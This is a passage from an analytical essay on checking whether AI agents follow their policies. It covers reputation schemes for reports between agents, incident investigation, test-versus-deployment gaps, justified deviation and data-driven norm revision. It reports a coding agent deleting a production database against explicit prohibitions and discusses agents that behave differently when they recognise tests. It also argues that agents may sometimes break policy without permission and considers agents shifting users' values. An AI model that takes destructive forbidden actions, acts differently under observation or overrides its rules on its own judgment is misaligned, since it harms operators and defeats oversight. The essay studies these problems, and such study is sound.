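The version with growing penalties replaces *f* with *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*), so each false report carries a larger penalty than the one before. With *k* = 3, ten true and ten false reports leave a reputation of 12/178, or 0.07, and triggering a check would take ten reports of that weight. This version came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent.

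The results depend on GPT-5-mini's judgments of which agents broke the rules. It missed some violations, so some of the reports that Ye and Steinhardt count as false may have been accurate. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference between good and bad agents, because the same judge assessed both. In a real marketplace, probably far fewer than half of the agents would be bad, so a larger share of the accusations against its members might be honest mistakes.

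### Finding out why a violation happened

Once a violation is confirmed, investigators can use the three checks to ask whether the policy's text covered the case correctly, whether the design allowed the forbidden action, and whether the agent departed from a policy and a design that were both sound.

Pitis and colleagues cite an incident from April 2026 in which a coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted a firm's production database. The agent's instructions explicitly prohibited destructive operations, so they covered the case and the agent violated them. The design was also at fault, because the agent had enough access to delete the data and nothing stopped the command. The firm needed to remove that access or require a person's approval for deletions, since a clearer prohibition would have been a poor remedy.

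The agent later stated that it had violated every principle given to it. Such a statement is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model generates its explanation from the text in its context, much as it generates any other answer, and has no reliable record of the computation that led to the command. The list of commands and the instructions in force at the time are better evidence.

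How an incident comes to light depends on who can recognise the harm. A firm will soon notice that its database is gone, but bad advice is harder to spot because people ask for advice when they don't know the answer. In March 2024, the news organisation The Markup reported that New York's MyCity chatbot was telling businesses to break the law, and the chatbot was still running in April. The applicable rule was the law, so journalists didn't need access to the system to show that the answers contradicted it. To find the cause, an investigator would need to know what material the chatbot had received, because the fault lay in that material if it misstated the law and in the chatbot's design or behaviour if it didn't.

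Investigators can replay the conversation many times if the operator has kept the policy and model versions, all tool calls with their results, and any guard decisions. If the agent breaks the rule in 40 of 100 replays, it has a strong tendency to fail in that situation, and a clearer instruction or a guard may help. If it breaks the rule in none of them, the violation may have been a rare accident, but the true rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. The replay may also have left out whatever caused the failure.

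### From tests to real customers

An agent that tested well can still produce unexpected violations in deployment, partly because it handles many more conversations there than in testing. An agent that completes 200 test runs without a violation may still break the policy in up to about 1.5 per cent of runs. At an airline with 10,000 conversations a day, that could mean up to about 150 violations daily.

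Real conversations also differ from invented ones. When Pitis and colleagues trained their verifier on artificial insurance calls, its score on other artificial calls stopped improving after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on real calls kept rising. Tests on artificial calls alone would have missed this later improvement. Similarly, Ye and Steinhardt's agents trained on harmful material would have seemed to report one another honestly if they had been tested only in the fishing simulation.

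A model that recognises tests would be a more serious problem. A simulated customer may write unusually tidy messages, and a test database may contain obviously invented names. If an agent behaves differently when such cues are present, more tests of the same kind will make the estimated compliance rate more precise but no more accurate. Testers can reduce the risk by building tasks from real records with the personal details changed. They can also compare the violation rates in tests and in deployment, using the same monitor for both. A large gap would show that the tests predicted behaviour in deployment poorly, but it would not prove that the agent recognises tests, since real customers may make harder requests.

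Legal duties also differ in whether they apply to an agent's behavior. Pitis and colleagues drew 52 yes-or-no questions from sources including the European Union's AI Act and its data-protection law, US rules for investment advice and medical privacy, and a security standard for card payments. Many of these questions concern a particular interaction, such as whether a chatbot discloses that it is an AI. A single reply can break the underlying rule, and an auditor can establish this from the transcript.

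A duty to have a safety plan, test a model or keep a monitor running applies instead to the organisation's procedures. An auditor can confirm from documents that the organisation meets it, even if the agent breaks its policy every day. The monitor could be running and still mark a quarter of all violations as compliant, as some versions of the verifier did. To estimate how many violations a monitor misses, an auditor has to read conversations that raised no alarm. With the error rates in the airline example, the auditor would have to read about 1,900 of them, on average, to find one missed violation.

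## Justified deviation and the revision of policies

A monitor reports every departure from a policy as a violation, but some departures are better than compliance. A robot that breaks rule R3 to call for help for an unconscious person does what her family and doctor would want, and probably what the people who wrote R3 would want. A justified deviation is a departure that the norms behind the policy support. The argument for letting agents deviate has three premises.

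1. Policies omit some cases that their writers did not foresee.
2. In some of those cases, following the text defeats the norm behind it.
3. When the text defeats the norm, a good agent follows the norm.
4. Therefore a good agent sometimes deviates from its policy.

The first premise is hard to deny for a hospital or a home. Ending a policy with "in all other cases, ask a person" makes it formally cover every case, but this would not have repaired R3, because R3 already applies to the unconscious person and gives the wrong result.

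### Medical records and a late train

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to control access to patients' records, and its policy allows access only to staff registered on the patient's care team. An unconscious woman arrives, and the emergency doctor, who is not on her team, asks the agent whether she is allergic to any drugs. The norm behind the policy is that people who treat a patient may see what they need in order to treat her. The policy's writers used registration as a proxy for treating a patient, but this doctor is treating the woman without being registered. If the agent refuses, it follows the policy's text but goes against the norm, so the second premise holds in this case.

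De Vos and colleagues describe a case that looks similar. Pınar, a researcher in Utrecht, has agreed to meet her colleague Jaime at Dagstuhl on a Sunday evening to prepare a research proposal. To promote sustainability, her university requires staff to take the train to cities less than 700 kilometres away. Her train is late, and the taxi service at the nearest station closes at 20:00 and doesn't reopen until Monday. She may break her promise to Jaime if she keeps to the train, but flying would break the university's rule. De Vos and colleagues suggest that a well-designed software agent would reject the flight and phone the taxi company to negotiate a later pick-up.

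This example does not support the second premise. A late train is still more sustainable than a flight, so the rule still serves its purpose. The problem is that two norms conflict and somebody has to rank them. The late taxi is hardly a deviation either, because the company sets its own hours and can agree to extend them. Asking the people who made a rule to waive it is often better than breaking it.

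The third premise is the weakest, because it ignores the agent's mistakes. Suppose a share *p* of cases are genuine exceptions, the agent recognises a share *c* of them, and it mistakes a share *f* of ordinary cases for exceptions. If each correct deviation does an amount of good *G* and each mistaken one does an amount of harm *H*, letting the agent deviate does more good than harm only if

*pcG* > (1 − *p*)*fH*.

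If one case in 1,000 is an exception, and the agent recognises 90 per cent of exceptions and misjudges 1 per cent of ordinary cases, the gain from a correct deviation (*G*) has to be more than 11 times the harm from a mistaken one (*H*). Saving a patient from a fatal allergic reaction may well be worth 11 needless disclosures of an allergy list. An airline agent that waives the fare rules for hardship would probably not meet this condition, since a mistaken refund costs about as much as a correct one is worth. The premise is therefore plausible only where following the text in an exceptional case does much more damage than a mistaken deviation, or where the agent makes very few mistakes.

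### Three ways to challenge a deviation

Singh and Singh, in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* (2023), ask what makes a deviation legitimate. They argue that an agent should not simply compare the penalty with the gain, because the penalty should depend on whether the deviation was legitimate and so cannot also determine legitimacy.

Their account adapts the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication, in which anyone who speaks in public makes "validity claims" that others can challenge. Singh and Singh apply three of these claims to actions. The objective claim is that the facts were as the agent states. The subjective claim concerns what the agent believed and intended. The practical claim is that the action was justified in its social context. The table shows all three for their example of a driverless car that crosses to the wrong side of the road to avoid a collision,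 and for the hospital.

| Claim | Challenge to the car | Challenge to the records agent |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Was a collision imminent? | Did the patient need urgent treatment? |
| Subjective | Did the car believe that it was about to collide? | Did the agent release the record because of the emergency? |
| Practical | Was it wise to risk head-on collisions to avoid a minor one? | Could the agent have released the allergy list alone? |

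A defensible deviation should survive all three challenges. If the agent gave the doctor the woman's whole psychiatric history, the emergency would be real and the motive sound, but the practical claim would fail.

Singh and Singh draw on court cases because disputes that reach a court tend to be difficult and argued at length by both sides. In *Ploof v. Putnam* (1910), the Vermont Supreme Court held that necessity justified a man tying his boat to a stranger's dock during a storm. *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) protected a therapist's notes from disclosure in court. In *Tarasoff* (1976), a patient had told his psychiatrist that he intended to kill a woman, and he killed her two months later. The Supreme Court of California allowed her parents' claim that the psychiatrist should have warned her. Confidentiality therefore has a limit when someone is in imminent danger. Singh and Singh conclude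 from *Palsgraf* that nobody has a duty to deviate if they could not have foreseen the harm that compliance would cause.

Their use of *Masterpiece Cakeshop* (2018) is less convincing. They cite it to show that personal values do not excuse discrimination, but the US Supreme Court ruled in favour of the baker who had refused to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, because a state commission had shown hostility to his religion.

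The three questions also leave a lot to judgement. Singh and Singh imagine a volunteer who helps poor borrowers with loan applications and overstates a client's income. They think the overstatement fails if the aim is to get the client an expensive house, since a large debt may not be in the client's interest. But they think it may be valid on all three counts if it offsets the bank's bias against minorities. One could object that the client still gets a debt based on a false income, and that reporting the bank would help its other customers too. People can use the framework to identify what they disagree about, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement. For difficult cases, Singh and Singh suggest asking a person.

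### The upstream defence

De Vos and colleagues mention a narrower justification for deviating, an "upstream" argument that the formal policy omitted a possibility that the underlying informal policy allowed. The records agent could use this defence. The hospital's informal policy was that those treating the patient may see her record, and whoever turned it into a list of registered staff left out the emergency doctor. Similarly, the court in *Ploof* held that there had been no trespass, because the law of trespass already made an exception for necessity.

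The defence applies to a run that is in N, the set of runs acceptable under the norms, but outside P, the set that the policy allows. This is not enough to justify the run, since a policy need not allow every acceptable run. If an airline has chosen to compensate passengers with certificates, an agent that pays cash cannot claim that the policy's writers forgot about cash. Anyone who uses the defence must show that the omission was an oversight, and drafts, minutes and the writers' testimony are better evidence of that than the agent's opinion. The defence also requires showing that the agent had no equally good option within the policy. If the care robot could have called within two minutes of a smoke alarm, it cannot defend a call after three by pointing out that the fire brigade would have accepted it.

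An agent using the upstream defence admits breaking a policy whose text is clear, whereas an appeal to a loophole relies on text that supports more than one action. The upstream defence does not cover Pınar's flight, because nothing suggests that her university's informal policy allowed staff to fly whenever a train was late.

### Rationalisation, hidden motives and predictability

An agent that is allowed to deviate from a policy for good reasons can invent those reasons. De Vos and colleagues' answer to the traveller's problem shows how easily this could happen. The agent gives three reasons against flying, but only the sustainability rule is in its list of norms. A language model generates the other two on the spot, that the flight would be uncomfortable and that it would be a poor use of public money, and presents them as explanations. Both support the rule, but the same model could as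 easily have generated reasons for flying, such as keeping a promise. Customers can also invent reasons. Once people learn that an airline's agent makes exceptions for customers with a dying relative, some will falsely claim to have one.

Requiring evidence that neither the agent nor the customer could have made up, such as a hospital's admission record, deals with the objective claim but not the subjective one, since outsiders cannot observe an agent's motives or rely on its own account of them. But they can test what its behaviour depends on. The hospital could replay the doctor's request, changing only the emergency to a routine check with the patient awake. If the agent still releases the record, its decision did not depend on the emergency. This test works better on software than on people, who would remember having faced the same decision before.

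Predictability is harder to replace. Other people and agents plan on the assumption that an agent will follow its policy, and a proof that a design respects the policy does not cover an agent that may set the policy aside. Singh and Singh reply that justified deviations are better evidence of benevolence and integrity than blind compliance is, and so give people more reason to trust the agent. That is true of a colleague whose judgement we know, but a patient who deals with a hospital's agent only once may be unable to tell a justified deviation from a malfunction. In a talk at the Dagstuhl seminar, the philosopher Judith Simon went further and argued that ethics cannot be delegated to machines at all, because it requires judgement that takes account of the situation.

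An agent remains partly predictable if it may deviate only from certain rules. At the same seminar, Ken Satoh described a planning system that treats legal norms as hard constraints, which every plan must satisfy, and ethical norms as soft constraints, which plans satisfy as far as possible. This division is convenient but too simple, because most people would break a legal norm such as a parking rule to save a life.

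### Writing an exception, asking or reporting

An agent that faces a bad rule has other options besides obeying it silently and breaking it silently.

| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The policy contains a written exception (a defeater) | people can validate and verify it in advance | somebody has to foresee the case |
| The agent asks a person | the decision rests with someone accountable | nobody may answer in time |
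| The agent deviates and reports it | it works in unforeseen emergencies | the harm from a mistake comes before the review |

Hospitals combine the first and third options in "break-the-glass" access. A doctor outside the care team can open a record by declaring an emergency, and the system logs the access for later review. This access complies with the policy instead of deviating from it. The policy's writers need only decide who may declare an emergency and who reviews the access, without listing every kind of emergency. The scheme depends on the review, because if nobody reads the log, anyone who is curious can declare an emergency.

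Asking a person works for the traveller, who has hours to spare, though her travel office may be closed on a Sunday. It works less well for the care robot, which has two minutes under R2. Asking too often also causes problems, because a nurse who receives 50 requests a night will start to approve them without reading them.

The third option needs a report that does not depend on the agent's honesty, so the tools should record the deviation themselves. Deciding in advance how to respond to a deviation also helps. In *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025) propose that when an agent breaks a commitment to a colleague, the violation should automatically create a new commitment, such as reassigning the task or referring it to a human reviewer. Their plan is for future software teams, and they have not yet tested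 this part.

AI developers' behaviour documents allow some deviation but limit what kind. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, but it also contains rules that no user or business customer can override. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models generally favours good judgement over strict rules, but it includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create biological weapons, which apply however persuasive an argument for crossing them seems. When Claude disagrees with what it has been asked to do, Anthropic wants it to raise concerns or decline rather than take drastic action on its own, partly because it may lack context or be the target of deception.

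This preference for doing less makes sense for a chatbot, because a user who is refused can usually look elsewhere. It works badly for the care robot and the records agent, because in their cases declining to act causes the harm. A sensible rule for such agents is to follow a written exception if there is one and otherwise to ask. The agent should deviate without permission only if waiting would cause serious harm, and then take the smallest step that prevents it, such as releasing the allergy list but not the whole record.

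### Revising norms from recorded behaviour

If the records agent makes the same justified deviation every week, the hospital should change the policy. The Dagstuhl working group on changing norms envisaged organisations revising their norms in light of members' values, observed violations and how well the norms achieve their purpose. But a violation does not show in which direction to revise a norm. The working group on concepts suggested that if drivers ignore the speed signs outside a school, the answer may be a speed bump.

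Dell’Anna, Alechina and colleagues automated part of the process in *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2022), which they summarised in an *Extended Abstract* (2023). Their method revises prohibitions that have a condition, a forbidden state and a deadline. For example, a car that enters the second kilometre of a motorway must not exceed 70 km/h until it reaches the seventh.

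The method starts from recorded runs, here the journeys of individual vehicles. An evaluator outside the system, either a person or a program, labels each journey as good or bad for the system's objectives. The method does not need to know why. It then generates candidate norms of a chosen type:

- a weaker norm forbids only part of what the old one did, for example by ending at the fifth kilometre;
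- a stronger norm forbids everything the old one did and more, for example by covering lorries too;
- an altered norm may forbid some new behaviour and allow some that the old one forbade.

It picks the most accurate norm from a random sample of candidates, or keeps the old norm if that is at least as accurate. Accuracy is the share of journeys on which the norm agrees with the evaluator, either by allowing a journey the evaluator judges good or by forbidding one it judges bad. If 60 of 100 journeys are good and 40 are bad, a norm that allows 50 of the good ones and forbids 30 of the bad ones has an accuracy of 0.8.

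Dell'Anna and colleagues ran 100 simulations of a motorway, each with 1,500 vehicles and a randomly generated norm. Three-quarters of the drivers always complied, while the rest ignored the norm and drove as fast as they could. A journey counted as good if the vehicle's emissions stayed below a set limit and it took less than 450 seconds, the time it takes to drive ten kilometres at 80 km/h. The norms mentioned only speed, distance and the type of vehicle, so the method had to find a driving rule that would help meet the emissions goal.

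| Norm | Mean accuracy | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.54 | |
| Weaker | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Stronger | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Altered | 0.78 | 0.24 |

Weakening helped little because the original norms were mostly too weak already. Across all experiments, accuracy improved on average by about 30 per cent on the journeys used for the revision, but by only about 13 per cent on new journeys.

The random starting norms left a lot of room for improvement, and a rule written by experts would probably leave less. Accuracy on recorded journeys also does not show how drivers would react to the new norm, since they made those journeys under the old one. Drivers limited to 70 km/h until the seventh kilometre might make up the time afterwards and emit more there.

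### Fitting the policy to the conduct

Redefining a policy as whatever agents already do guarantees perfect compliance, but it does not show whether their conduct is acceptable. If P is set equal to A, the set of actual runs, then A ⊆ P is true by definition. Singh and Singh mention that Tesla announced an "assertive" mode in which its cars might roll through a stop, although traffic law generally requires a complete one. Many human drivers also roll through stops, but that is a poor reason to build the behavior into a car.

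Dell'Anna and colleagues avoid this problem as long as the evaluator's labels don't depend on what agents usually do, but poor labels bring it back. Suppose staff outside the care team open 300 records in a month, 20 in emergencies and the rest out of curiosity or convenience. Patients seldom find out who has read their records, so only two complain, both about needless access. The hospital could label each access by whether it drew a complaint, or have a reviewer read each case.

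| Revised rule | Accuracy if no complaint means "good" | Accuracy if a reviewer labels each case |
|---|---|---|
| Allow all access | 99% | 7% |
| Allow access only in emergencies | 7% | 100% |

With the wrong labels, the method would recommend abolishing confidentiality. Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight, so a rule that forbids nothing is 99.9 per cent accurate even if one run in 1,000 ends in a death. Dell'Anna and colleagues plan to allow for finer evaluations than good and bad. Until then, people need to validate a revised norm like any other proposal, preferably including people who gain nothing from the change.

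### Repeating the checks

Which results survive a revision depends on its direction. Suppose P′ is the new policy and the agent's design and behaviour stay the same.

| Change | Validation | Verification | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker policy (P ⊆ P′) | repeat, because P′ may allow unacceptable runs | the old proof still holds | runs that complied still comply |
| Stronger policy (P′ ⊆ P) | repeat, because P′ may rule out something people need | repeat | repeat |
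| Altered policy | repeat | repeat | repeat |

However, design and behaviour seldom stay the same. The airline agent reads its policy at the start of every conversation, so a new sentence about certificates can affect how it handles cancellations. Engineers also have to translate the new clause for the guard, and may introduce an error. An airline that weakens one rule should therefore repeat all three checks, including tests of unchanged clauses. In Calinescu and colleagues' process for the care robot, developers who find a problem at any stage can return to an earlier one, even to reconsider what the robot is able to do.

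An unchanged policy that was valid last year may fail validation now because norms have changed. A new law may entitle passengers to cash refunds, or the care robot's user may decide after a bad fall that she wants it to call every time. If the policy fails, its replacement needs validation, verification and compliance checks. Even if it passes, the verification and compliance results may be out of date, because people behave differently when their norms change. A model in which the user usually refuses help no longer describes her, and past conversations are a poor sample of the requests passengers will make once they know about the law.

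Agents can also change the norms they are checked against. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping norms and values aligned by refining the norms and by "influencing the values" of the people in the system. Schools and public health campaigns openly influence people's values. But if an airline's agent spends a year telling passengers that refunds are unreasonable, a survey of those passengers may find that they agree. The policy would then pass validation because the agent had lowered their expectations. The airline could check for this by also surveying people who have never dealt with the agent.
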